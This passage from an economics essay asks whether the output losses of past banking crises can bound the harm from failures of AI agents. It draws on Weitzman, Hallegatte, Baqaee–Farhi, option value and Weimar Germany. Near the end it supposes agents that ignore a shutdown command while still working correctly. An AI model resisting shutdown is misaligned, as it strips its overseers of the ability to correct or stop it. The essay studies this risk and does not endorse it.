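| Everyone alive plus future people | Depends on how many one counts |

The last three rows extend a small-risk value to a certainty, so nobody could actually pay those sums.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be unbounded, a result known as the dismal theorem.

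An expected loss is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its loss. The sum is finite if probability falls fast enough as losses grow. Probability falls very quickly in the tails of a bell curve, but it falls more slowly than exponentially in a fat-tailed distribution, so the expected loss may be infinite.

Weitzman expected fat tails because nobody knows the true distribution. Forecasters have to estimate its spread from past data, which contain few or no extreme events. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, a forecaster who is unsure how wide it is should use a distribution with fatter tails. Climate change was his main example. By his very crude estimate, if governments tighten policy only gradually, there is about a 5% chance that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. The earth has not been that hot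 for hundreds of millions of years, so there is no relevant record of the damage.

William Nordhaus of Yale, the theorem's best-known critic, gives a simpler version of it (Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*). Let c be consumption after a disaster, as a share of its normal level. Suppose the harm grows like c^(1−α) as c approaches zero, where a higher α means a stronger aversion to risk. Suppose the probability density of such outcomes shrinks like c^k, where a lower k means a fatter tail. Probability times harm is then c^(1−α+k), and the total over all outcomes down to zero is finite only if

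k + 2 − α > 0

With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the condition holds, and the worst outcomes add almost nothing. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, it fails, and the total loss grows without limit as worse outcomes are included. In arbitrary units, the total is 18 when losses are added up until consumption falls to 1% of normal, 198 at 0.01%, and 1,998 at 0.0001%.

If Weitzman is right, most of the expected loss comes from outcomes that have never occurred, so the worst crisis on record is nearly irrelevant to it. He borrowed Posner's definition of a catastrophe as harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before, which conflicts with the assumption of continuity needed to draw an upper limit from earlier events.

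Weitzman put a price on the extinction of civilisation, much like the value of a statistical life, to get a finite answer rather than conclude that society should spend without limit. He described this price as "presumably very big". Nobody has measured it, and the results depend heavily on it.

The main objection, from Nordhaus, is that the theorem needs both fat tails and harm that becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero, and that the second assumption has absurd consequences. A society that accepted it would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid whether the chance of impact was one in ten billion or unimaginably smaller. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would itself be ruinous. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so, just as health economists put a finite value on avoiding a statistical death.

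Nordhaus is right about this, and it removes the infinite loss. Jones also avoids it in his models by counting death as zero rather than minus infinity. But a finite loss can still be enormous, and Nordhaus thinks that tail events are sometimes extremely important. His other argument is that past collapses in consumption, which he examined in two historical databases, did not have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. This is less convincing, because Weitzman's complaint was that past data contain little information about outcomes worse than any in them. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formalism, and his point about past data does not depend on the loss being infinite.

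### What the crisis figures are measured in

Despite these difficulties, a full money measure of harm may still be possible. A government could choose a value for deaths, add lost output, adopt a rule about future people and defend the total. People could dispute that total, as they can dispute many of the numbers governments use.

Past GDP losses, such as the $35 trillion for a median banking crisis on a world scale, include nothing for deaths. To restate that figure in the fuller measure, someone would have to estimate how many deaths past crises caused. To turn the result into a ceiling, they would also need to know the largest number of people that a failure of AI agents could kill. The value of a statistical life converts a number of deaths into dollars, but the number has to come from somewhere else, and banking crises are a poor source for it. If a failure cost $35 trillion in output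 and also killed 1% of the world's population, the deaths would add another $80 trillion even at a tenth of the American value per life.

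## Destroyed physical capacity

A failure of AI agents could wreck power stations, ports and factories without killing anyone. These are part of an economy's physical capacity, which is a stock, measured at a single moment. Output is a flow, measured over a period. A taxi is part of the stock, and the rides it gives in a year are part of the flow.

Suppose a country's capital is worth three times its yearly GDP, and a disaster destroys a tenth of it. The country is at once poorer by 30% of a year's GDP. The formula already used for epidemics, Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), gives the effect on output:

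0.9^(1/3) = 0.965

Output falls by only about 3.5%, because capital earns a third of income and the workforce is intact. When the country rebuilds, GDP counts the new factories as output. GDP is "gross" because statisticians don't deduct capital that wears out, and they don't deduct capital that a disaster destroys either. A country that spends 5% of its GDP replacing wrecked bridges has the same GDP as one that spends 5% on additional bridges, but only the second ends up with more bridges than before.

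In a banking crisis, by contrast, output falls while factories remain intact. The United States lost output worth 30% of a year's GDP this way in the four years from 2007. If nobody rebuilt after the disaster in the example, the same four-year formula would give a loss of about 14% of a year's GDP, roughly half the loss from the banking crisis, even though the disaster destroyed capital worth 30% of GDP.

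### How lost capital becomes lost output

*The Indirect Cost of Natural Disasters*, a World Bank paper by Hallegatte (2015), separates asset losses (the fall in the capital stock) from output losses (the fall in the flow of production). In a simple theory these are the same loss measured in two ways, because a machine is worth the present value of what it will produce, so adding them would count the loss twice. In one example, capital accounts for a third of output and is worth three times annual output, so an extra dollar of capital yields about 11 cents of output a year. Losing capital worth 30% of GDP then lowers output by about 3.3% of GDP a year, and the present value of that lost output is also 30% of GDP (3.3 ÷ 0.11).

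If this theory held, an output figure that counted all future years would fully reflect destroyed capital. But the theory often fails, usually because output losses are larger than it predicts.

The figure of 3.5% assumes that the survivors can move the remaining capital to wherever it is most useful. Hallegatte and Vogt-Schilb (2016), in *Are Losses from Natural Disasters More Than Just Asset Losses?*, point out that nobody can turn a road into a factory, or move a little-used road to replace a busy one. A disaster destroys busy and quiet roads alike, so the lost capital was on average more productive than the country's least useful road. If a tenth of every kind of capital disappears and none of the rest can be moved, output falls by about 10%. The present value of the lost output is then three times the value of the lost assets.

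Prices also don't reflect everything that public assets provide. After the 1989 earthquake in San Francisco, the Bay Bridge closed for a month. Hallegatte sees no reason why the cost of replacing the bridge should equal the business the city lost, since nobody sells the bridge's services on a market.

The speed of rebuilding matters as much as the initial fall in output. The table uses Hallegatte's assumption that the shortfall shrinks exponentially as repairs proceed. In every row, the disaster destroys capital worth 30% of GDP.

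| Time to repair 95% of the damage | Output lost over four years if capital can move | If capital cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 3 years | 3% | 10% |
| 10 years | 8% | 23% |
| Never | 14% | 40% |

The first row is a limiting case that Hallegatte uses to show why output is a poor measure of welfare. If people rebuild everything at once, using goods they would otherwise have consumed, output never falls, so measuring lost output would show no harm. But their consumption still drops by the full value of the lost assets, here 30% of a year's GDP.

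Slow rebuilding is even worse, because people lose output while they wait and still have to pay for the repairs. Hallegatte and Vogt-Schilb estimate that the present value of lost consumption is 10% larger than the asset losses if rebuilding takes one year and 50% larger if it takes ten, although their abstract gives 80% for the ten-year case.

How long rebuilding takes depends on more than money. The 2002 floods in Germany required about €10 billion of repairs, equal to ten days of national investment, but the work took more than three years. After the storms of 1999, France had too few roofers and glaziers. Such bottlenecks make total losses grow faster than the damage. In Hallegatte's model of Louisiana, a hurricane that destroys less than $50 billion of assets causes almost no loss beyond the damage itself, but one that destroys more than $200 billion causes total losses twice as large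 as the damage. Scaling up from smaller disasters would therefore underestimate the losses from larger ones.

Hallegatte reviews studies of GDP after real disasters, some of which find faster long-run growth and others slower. The size of the disaster seems to explain part of the disagreement. Felbermayr and Gröschl, whom he cites, found that the largest tenth of disasters reduced GDP growth by 3% on average, but they detected no effect from small ones. Another study found that in Vietnam, costly disasters raised short-term growth while deadly ones lowered output. Rebuilding can raise GDP if workers and factories were idle before the disaster. Hallegatte rightly does not count this as a benefit of the disaster, because a government could have employed the same people to build better houses without losing the old ones.

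### Inputs that are hard to replace

The examples so far treat a dollar of capital as equally important wherever it is. A result that Charles Hulten proved in 1978 seems to justify something close to this. In an efficient economy, a small shock to a producer's productivity changes total output in proportion to the producer's sales:

percentage change in output ≈ (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in its productivity

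Buyers purchase more of an input until the last unit is worth just what it costs. Spending on the input therefore shows how much a small change in its supply would matter, and an economist can ignore the rest of the supply chain.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that this rule is accurate only for small shocks. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, so the rule implies that equal shocks to them would do equal damage, yet almost anyone would expect the loss of electricity to be worse. For large shocks, the damage also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily users can replace one input with another. At an elasticity of 1, the share of spending on each input stays the same when prices change. At 0.2, a 10% rise in the relative price of electricity leads users to cut their relative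 use of it by only about 2%.

Take an economy with two inputs, electricity E and everything else X, both set to 1 at the start. Electricity has 5% of spending and the elasticity is 0.2. The standard formula for output is

Y = [0.05 × E^(−4) + 0.95 × X^(−4)]^(−1/4)

where −4 comes from (0.2 − 1) ÷ 0.2. Now halve the electricity and leave everything else alone. The bracket becomes 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 = 1.75, and output is 1.75^(−1/4) = 0.87, a fall of 13%. The share rule gives 0.5^0.05 = 0.97, a fall of 3.4%. If electricity drops by 90%, output falls by 79%, against 11% by the share rule.

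The rule fails because it holds electricity's share of spending at 5%. As electricity becomes scarce, users bid up its price, and its share rises to 46% when half the supply is lost and to more than 99% when nine tenths is lost. The result is sensitive to the elasticity, as the table shows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if electricity halves | If electricity falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
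| 1 (the share rule) | 3.4% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 79% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 90% |

Low elasticities of substitution are realistic in the short run. For their main model of the US economy, Baqaee and Farhi chose 0.001 between the various goods that firms buy from one another, and 0.5 between those goods and labour, in line with earlier estimates. They also tested their approach on the oil shocks of the 1970s. Between 1972 and 1979, spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP to 7.6%, while oil production fell about 13% below its trend. The estimated loss of world output is 0.23% when calculated with the 1972 share, and 0.61%, almost three times as much, with the average of the two shares.

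The oil shocks are good evidence for the mechanism but not for losses as large as 79%. The world lost about an eighth of its expected oil rather than nine tenths, and even the corrected loss was under 1% of output. Over months or years, people would also buy generators and reorganise their work, which would raise the elasticity and reduce the loss.

Even so, a large enough shortage could quickly reach the output bound. If a 90% cut in electricity lowered output by 79%, the lost output would match the US loss from the banking crisis in less than five months.

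Supply chains can concentrate damage in the same way. Hallegatte and Vogt-Schilb describe the 2011 floods in Thailand, when Toyota lost more production than any other carmaker because it had lost a critical supplier, although the water reached none of its own plants. World production of hard disks dropped by 30% over six months, partly because factories outside Thailand could not get parts.

### Recovery after wartime bombing

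The best evidence that economies can recover from the destruction of physical capacity comes from the Second World War. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) used the Allied bombing of Japan to test why cities grow where they do. They found that most cities returned to their old position in the ranking of city sizes within about 15 years, which would not have happened if growth were purely random.

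In a later study of 114 Japanese cities, Davis and Weinstein found that a typical city recovered its population, its share of the country's manufacturing and even the industries it had before. According to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, the atomic bomb completely destroyed the centre of Hiroshima, but within five years the pattern of activity across the city had returned to its pre-war state.

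This evidence doesn't quite support the output bound, though a defender could argue from it that people rebuild what they lose, so the temporary fall in output is most of the harm. Davis and Weinstein compared cities with one another, and every city could regain its rank even if the whole country had become permanently poorer. Fifteen years is also nearly four times as long as the window in the output-loss formula.

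Recovery was not automatic either. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a review of research on bombing, cites a study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm in which West German cities recovered much as Japan's had, but East German cities did not. The Allies bombed both parts of the country, so the difference probably arose after the war, when the two states ran their economies very differently.

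Much of what Japan needed for rebuilding had survived. Millions of people who had left the cities during the raids could return, and they still knew how to run the destroyed industries. Davis and Weinstein emphasize the advantages of the sites most, such as rivers, coasts and plains, which bombing does not remove. Hiroshima's outskirts had also survived, and other countries could still supply food, fuel and machinery.

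Outside help matters in smaller disasters too. Hallegatte and Vogt-Schilb cite research finding that, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, damaged firms recovered sooner if they had suppliers and customers outside the affected area.

An AI failure might leave less outside help and fewer skilled workers for rebuilding than past crises did. Agents that share a faulty model could fail in many countries at once, leaving no unaffected region to send parts. Firms that had relied on agents for years might also have few employees who could run a plant without them. Both possibilities are speculative. However, a failure that left most buildings standing and most people alive would be easier to recover from than the bombing of Japan.

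### What failing agents could destroy, and what they could only interrupt

The damage an agent can do depends on which systems it can access. If agents freeze payments, delete records or send deliveries to the wrong place, they interrupt production, but the equipment is still there, and output resumes once operators restore the software and data.

To destroy equipment, agents would need control over machines that can damage themselves or their surroundings. A generator can tear itself apart if someone connects it out of step with the grid, and a pipeline can burst if the pressure rises too far. Mechanical relief valves and other safeguards that work without software reduce this risk. A long interruption can also destroy capacity, as when metal sets solid in a smelter without power or a mine floods because its pumps have stopped. The largest losses would probably come from war, where agents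 already recommend actions to commanders and could contribute to destruction by conventional weapons.

Disaster research suggests that interrupted services often do more harm than damaged buildings. In a survey that Hallegatte cites, half of the Florida households that had to move after the 2004 hurricanes left because they had lost utilities such as running water, while 37% left mainly because of structural damage.

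*Business Blackout* (2015), a study by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, estimates the cost of a hypothetical cyberattack that cuts off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. The US economy would lose $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. According to Fortune (2015), the hackers in the milder version disable 50 of almost 700 generators in the north-east, causing a blackout of about four days. In the extreme version they disable 100, and the cost is about 6% of US GDP.

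The 93 million people in the blackout were about 29% of the US population. If all of them had produced nothing for four days, the country would have lost roughly 0.3% of a year's GDP, or some $50 billion. Most of the $243 billion must therefore come from something other than the hours without power. Lincoln Daily News' *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid could cost economy $1 trillion* (2015) attributes the losses to damage to infrastructure and business supply chains over five years. Insurance claims could reach $71.1 billion. Global Reinsurance's *Insurance claims could hit $71bn* reported that the largest category, up to $25.4 billion, would be for business that firms lose because a supplier has stopped.

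These estimates partly support the bounding argument. Even the extreme version costs only about a fifth as much, relative to GDP, as the US banking crisis. If the worst that agents could do was to repeat that extreme version, a bound based on the 2008 crisis would be well above the harm.

But the scenario is not a worst case, because Lloyd's chose an event within the one-in-200-year range that insurers should prepare for. The attackers were also human and could not reach most of the country's generators. Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015) lists direct damage to assets as part of the total, alongside lost sales and supply-chain losses, so only part of the trillion dollars is lost output.

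Lost output measures the harm from an interruption fairly well, since production stops while the equipment survives. It becomes less accurate as more of the harm consists of destroyed equipment, especially if people replace the equipment quickly and statisticians count the replacement as new production.

### A measure that registers lost stocks

Inclusive wealth is an attempt to measure the stocks directly. The economist Partha Dasgupta is one of its best-known advocates. It adds up everything from which a society can produce well-being: buildings and machines, people's health and skills, and natural resources such as forests and soil. With K for the amount of each stock and p for its value per unit,

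inclusive wealth = (p₁ × K₁) + (p₂ × K₂) + (p₃ × K₃) + …

Each p is a "shadow price", meaning what one more unit would add to well-being now and in the future. A wetland that protects a town from floods has a shadow price even if it has no market price.

If market prices are close to shadow prices, inclusive wealth in the opening example falls by about 30% of a year's GDP on the day of the disaster and recovers only as people rebuild. A banking crisis leaves most capital stocks unchanged at first, though wealth later falls below its earlier path if firms stop investing or unemployed people lose their skills. Inclusive wealth therefore reflects damage from the disaster that the output-loss figure can miss.

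Valuing lost stocks at shadow prices has the same weakness as Hulten's rule when losses are large. Shadow prices describe the value of one more unit, and they change when a large part of a stock disappears. In the earlier example, the lost half of the electricity is worth 2.5% of GDP at its original price, but output falls by 13%. An economist could recalculate the prices after the loss, but would need a model of an economy that nobody has observed.

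Adding everything together also allows a gain in one stock to cancel a loss in another. If a country loses its hospitals and gains data centres of equal value, the total stays the same, even though data centres cannot be used to treat patients. The total also depends on a discount rate and a forecast of how people will use each stock. Estimates that value people by their future earnings bring back the problem of pricing deaths.

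A single damage total, like an output-loss figure, doesn't show who bears the loss. In *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters*, Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues criticise most disaster assessments for relying on damage to physical assets and neglecting how well the affected people can cope. They estimate losses of well-being in 132 countries instead. Hallegatte reports, for example, that residents of informal settlements lost about $250 million of the roughly $2 billion total in the 2005 Mumbai floods, but that this was nearly everything they had saved.

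Measuring lost wealth instead of lost output would better capture destroyed capacity, but it would not put an upper bound on the harm. Banking crises destroy almost no plant or infrastructure, so the largest such loss in their record is close to zero. Wars and earthquakes have destroyed far more, but the damage they did to particular places does not limit what AI agents could destroy if they controlled equipment in many countries at once.

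## Irreversible change and foreclosed options

An output-loss figure doesn't measure how hard a change is to undo. It records a wrecked port, an extinct species and a lost constitution in the same way, as production lost over some number of years. People can rebuild the port with money, time and enough surviving skill, but restoring the constitution may take a war, and nobody can bring back the species. An argument that uses past output losses to bound the harm from AI catastrophe has to account for this difference, because an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition.

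### Irreversibility, severity and duration

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every change is irreversible in one sense, because time only runs forwards. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working cannot get those hours back. He suggests asking what it would cost to reverse a change, rather than whether anyone can. On that approach, a change is irreversible if the people affected could not undo it at a cost and within a time they could bear, and other changes are irreversible to different degrees. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost–benefit analysis, gives the example of farmers clearing an ancient forest, where a new one may eventually grow that looks much the same but has a different ecology.

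Irreversibility is different from severity. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but hardly matters. A panic that freezes every bank account in a country for a week is severe, but it mostly ends when the banks reopen. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) drew on definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and complex systems research, and listed potential irreversibility separately from the scale of the harm.

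Irreversibility is also different from duration. A fire can destroy the only copy of a manuscript in a minute. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that a collapsed civilisation might stay collapsed for centuries and still be able to recover. A failure to recover by some date therefore doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Proving that requires an explanation of what removed the ways to recover. The lasting output losses that economists find after banking crises don't meet this standard, since better policy might still remove them.

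### Recovery as an assumption

Economists seldom have to make these distinctions, according to Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister. His lecture of May 2026, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), observes that recessions, financial crises, floods, fires and wars have a feature in common that economists rarely mention, which is that recovery is possible. He shows what changes without it by adding one term to a standard formula for welfare:

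W = expected value of ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c) × S dt

Here u(c) is the well-being people get from consumption c at time t, and ρ is the discount rate. The added term S equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A banking crisis lowers c for some years. Extinction sets S to 0, so every later year adds nothing to the sum.

Leigh's description of ordinary shocks, in which output falls and then rebounds, is too optimistic. Cerra and Saxena found that output typically does not return to its old path after a banking crisis. This doesn't affect Leigh's main point, because an economy on a lower path still has people in it and can grow, reform or catch up later. He also names Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck as a partial exception among economists. They showed that disasters can reduce welfare by far more than the expected loss of consumption suggests, especially when lost lives are also counted.

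The IMF's output-loss formula contains the same assumption, since it measures the distance from a trend that is assumed to continue. Leigh's S corrects this only for extinction. It has two values and stays at 1 as long as anyone is alive, even if a country loses its constitution or the world loses the capacity to rebuild. Leigh allows that a catastrophe that permanently rules out recovery could belong in the same category as extinction, but the current formula does not count it that way.

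### What an option is worth

Economists have a way to value smaller losses of this kind, developed in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Arrow and Fisher considered whether to log a redwood forest or keep it as wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable the wilderness will be.

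Suppose that clearing a forest for farmland brings in 10 units in the first period and can't be undone. In the second period, the farmland will be worth either 20 units more than the forest or 40 units less, with equal chances, and everyone will know which by then.

Clear it now: 10 + (½ × 20) + (½ × −40) = 0

Wait and see: 0 + (½ × 20) + (½ × 0) = 10

Waiting means giving up the first 10, but the owner then clears the forest only if the news is good. If no news were coming, not clearing now would be worth 0, because clearing later would lose 10 on average and the owner would never do it. The whole value of waiting therefore comes from being able to act on the news, and this quasi-option value is 10 here.

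The OECD lists three conditions for delay to have value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If no one will learn more by waiting, delay gains nothing. The table varies only the degree of irreversibility, which is set by what it would cost the owner to restore the forest in the second period.

| Cost of restoring the forest | Value of clearing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
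| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 or more | 0 | 10 |

When restoring the forest is cheap, clearing it now is better because the owner can fix a mistake later. Once restoration costs more than 20, waiting is better. Above 40, the owner would not restore the forest even if clearing it proved to be a mistake, so it makes no difference whether restoration is possible.

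An irreversible step can still be worth taking. If farming brought in 25 in the first period, clearing the forest now would be worth 15 and waiting would still be worth 10. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher had always accepted this. They were answering a critic who had confused the quasi-option value, which is still 10 here, with the net advantage of waiting, which is now −5. *What's the Option?* separates the same two quantities, because investment theorists use "option value" for the net one. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can also fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

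A more practical exception arises when taking the step is the only way to get the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. They think most environmental decisions are different, because biologists can study a forest without anyone cutting it down. Deploying AI agents may be more like drilling for oil. Some faults in how agents interact might appear only when many of them are running, so developers would have to deploy some agents to learn about those faults. That favours a deployment small enough to withdraw over either waiting or committing fully.

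Few people have measured quasi-option values, and the results vary. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of the average amount they would pay. That survey was small and asked about a hypothetical choice.

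### Why lost options do not appear in output

If the owner clears the forest at once, measured output in the first period is 10 higher than if the owner had waited. The owner also loses an option worth 10, which the accounts don't record. If the news later turns out to be good, output rises by another 20 and no loss ever appears. If the news is bad, output may still look healthy. For example, the forest may have held a plant from which chemists could have made a valuable medicine. GDP would include the crops that replaced the forest, but it would not subtract the value of the lost medicine.

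GDP counts what people produce, so it usually leaves out options they never use, even if they value having them. Sunstein notes that many people would pay to keep a wild place open to visitors even if they are unsure they will ever go, and that US law requires officials to include such values when they assess damage to natural resources. Some options also have a market price. An investor may buy land for its gold even if the gold is too expensive to mine today. If a new law then bans mining there forever, the land loses value, but GDP is unchanged because no one was mining the gold.

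Giving up an option can even raise output. A hospital may train its nurses to work without its software so that they can carry on if the software fails. If the hospital cancels the training and the nurses treat more patients instead, output rises, and the loss would show only in a long failure. Leigh makes a similar point about whole economies. A society that doubles both its GDP and its risk of extinction has made a worse bargain than its national accounts show, because GDP doesn't include the risk.

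Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critic that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and then add it on, so a defender of the output bound can't correct it by adding a value for lost options. Estimating that value requires analysing the whole decision, including the available choices, their possible results and the odds of each. The output losses of past banking crises don't provide any of this information for a failure of AI agents.

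### Existential catastrophe as lost potential

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) likewise treats extinction as one of several ways humanity could lose its long-term future. Both writers consider these outcomes so bad mainly because of what they rule out afterwards. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh expresses Ord's "potential" in economists' terms as the option value of the species' survival.

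He also borrows a picture from Ord's later work, in which a curve shows how well humanity is doing over time and the area under it is the value of the future. An ordinary disaster makes a dent in the curve, while extinction removes everything after it occurs. Lost output can be used to estimate only the part of a dent that consists of lost production.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential catastrophe into three outcomes, which can overlap:

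- Extinction: no human beings are left alive.
- Irreversible collapse: people survive but can never regain the organisation, knowledge and technology that they would need for a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment: people may be numerous and well off, but they have lost any real influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back.

Output falls to zero in the first case and stays very low in the second. In the third, output may keep growing, for example if people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that run the economy well.

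Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it:

chance of an existential outcome = (chance of a catastrophe × chance of no recovery from it) + chance of an existential outcome without any catastrophe

Two equally likely catastrophes could reduce GDP by the same share but add different amounts of existential risk. If one leaves universities, governments and spare parts intact and has a 1% chance of permanently preventing recovery, while the other destroys them and has a 50% chance, the second adds fifty times as much existential risk. The last term in the formula covers gradual disempowerment, which may happen without a disaster and so without any output loss to measure.

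None of this shows that such outcomes are likely. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even severe global disruption need not lead to irreversible collapse, and that collapse need not lead to extinction, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone who claims that a failure of AI agents would be permanent has to explain why the survivors could not reorganise.

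People also disagree about how much lost potential matters. Leigh cites Derek Parfit's distinction between the total view, on which extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed, and person-affecting views, on which it wrongs only people who exist. Discounting can make the same future almost worthless. Leigh notes that at 5% a year, one life in the time of Columbus would outweigh the 8 billion people alive today. Few people would accept that conclusion, but the Basel Committee used a similar rate for lost output.

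### Germany after 1931

The German banking crisis of 1931 is a test of whether output reflects the loss of an important option. In July, one of Germany's largest banks, the Darmstädter und Nationalbank, or Danat, collapsed, and the government temporarily closed the others. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022), by Sebastian Doerr, Stefan Gissler, José-Luis Peydró and Hans-Joachim Voth, uses records of bank branches and of which firms banked where to estimate how heavily each city had depended on Danat before it failed. After the collapse, votes for the Nazi party rose more in the cities that had depended more on Danat, especially those with a history of anti-Semitism. After the Nazis took power, attacks on Jews and deportations were also more frequent in these cities.

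An earlier version of the study compared Danat with Dresdner Bank, which failed in the same crisis. Both failures seriously damaged the economies of cities that relied on the banks, but only dependence on Danat strongly predicted Nazi votes. Danat had a Jewish chairman, whom Nazi propaganda blamed for the crisis. Evidently, lost income alone did not determine how much political harm a bank failure would do.

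The table sets the political events beside Angus Maddison's historical estimates of German GDP.

| Year | GDP (1928 = 100) | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 100 | The Nazi party wins 2.6% of the vote |
| 1930 | 98 | It wins 18.3% |
| 1932 | 84 | It wins 37.3% in July and 33.1% in November |
| 1933 | 89 | Hitler becomes chancellor in January; by July all other parties are illegal |
| 1935 | 105 | One-party rule; new laws strip Jews of citizenship |
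| 1938 | 130 | One-party rule; a nationwide pogrom in November |

By 1935, German output had passed its old peak, and Germans had no lawful way to remove their government. The output lost from 1931 to 1934 was about 39% of a year's GDP if GDP would otherwise have stayed at its 1928 level, and about 70% if it would have grown by 2% a year. Both figures are lower than the 107.7% that the IMF database gives for Ireland after 2007, and Ireland kept its democracy. Germany's recovery also included a great deal of rearmament, which GDP counted like any other production.

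Germany's loss of democracy was not permanent. West Germans could vote out their government again from 1949 and East Germans from 1990. But restoring that option took a world war, defeat and foreign occupation, and the people the regime murdered never got it back. The loss was therefore close to irreversible, though not an existential catastrophe, and an output figure for 1931 to 1934 barely reflects it.

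The study's comparison of cities shows that the failure of Danat moved votes towards the Nazis, but it can't show that the republic would have survived without the banking crisis. Comparing cities doesn't measure the effects of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as the general mood or a national policy. The Nazis had already won 18.3% of the vote before the bank failed, and chancellors had been governing by emergency decree since 1930. Other research, by Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, links Nazi votes to the government's spending cuts and tax rises. Hitler became chancellor because President Hindenburg appointed him, nearly three months after an election in which his party had lost ground.

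So the bank failure was probably one cause among several. If it contributed at all, an event with a moderate output loss helped bring about a far greater harm. Even if it contributed nothing, the table shows that output recovered while people lost the power to change their rulers.

### Politics after other crises

Germany might be an exception. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. Government majorities also shrank, and parliaments became more divided.

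They found no similar effect after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that did not start in finance. If lost output caused the political damage, these other slumps should have caused it too. Voters may react differently to a financial crisis because they see someone to blame, or because they resent bailouts.

The comparison with recessions makes it less likely that the pattern is just a response to hard times, but it doesn't prove that crises cause extremism. Political trouble may come first, if a divided parliament regulates banks badly, or a long credit boom might feed both a crash and popular anger. The average effect is also a poor guide to the extreme outcome that matters here. Most of these countries kept their democracies, and Funke and colleagues found that the political effects largely faded within a decade. Voters can therefore usually reverse the political effects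 of a banking crisis at a later election, but Germany is an example of what can happen when they lose that chance.

### Which options matter

Someone could object that every event closes some options. The 2008 crisis closed banks, cancelled building projects and ended careers, and nobody calls these losses existential. If foreclosed options count as harm, it seems any event can look catastrophic.

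The harm from closing an option depends on how valuable the option was and what it would take to reopen it. When a bank closes, its customers can open accounts elsewhere within days. If voters elect an extremist government that keeps holding fair elections, they can remove it a few years later, though some of what it did may last. If the government abolishes elections, removing it may take a revolution or a war. After extinction, nobody is left to reopen any options. Most of the options that a crisis closes are either easy to reopen or worth little, and an assessment of the harm can safely leave them out.

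Precautions can also cause irreversible losses, and Sunstein warns that such losses often lie on both sides of a decision. Money spent on cutting greenhouse gas emissions is gone if climate change turns out to be mild, and a country that gives up coal may build nuclear plants with lasting risks of their own. A long ban on AI agents would also close options. If agents would have helped to find a cure for a disease, a five-year delay would be irreversible for the patients who died in the meantime. Deciding whether to deploy agents therefore requires comparing the likely losses from deploying them with those from waiting, even though a failure might be irreversible.

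Reopening an option may also require something other than money. Sunstein describes a second idea of irreversibility, from environmental ethics, in which some losses are different in kind from any payment. People who mourn an extinct species of tiger don't think of it as equal to a certain number of dollars, even if they would have spent only a limited amount to save it. For losses like this, a description of what is gone and what it would take to get it back is more informative than a dollar total.

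Some options are valuable mainly because they keep other options open. Once Germans could no longer dismiss their government, its laws, spending and choice of enemies became much harder to reverse. For people who rely on AI agents, the closest equivalent to the power to dismiss a government is the ability to correct the agents or shut them down.

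## Loss of control, and grading it in dollars

People can lose control of AI systems before any damage occurs. If a company's agents ignore a shutdown command but keep processing invoices correctly, the company has lost control of them and output hasn't changed. But researchers and legislators often grade loss of control by the deaths or dollar losses that follow. If those grades measured control well, a ceiling on dollar losses would also limit how much control people could lose.

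### How definitions differ

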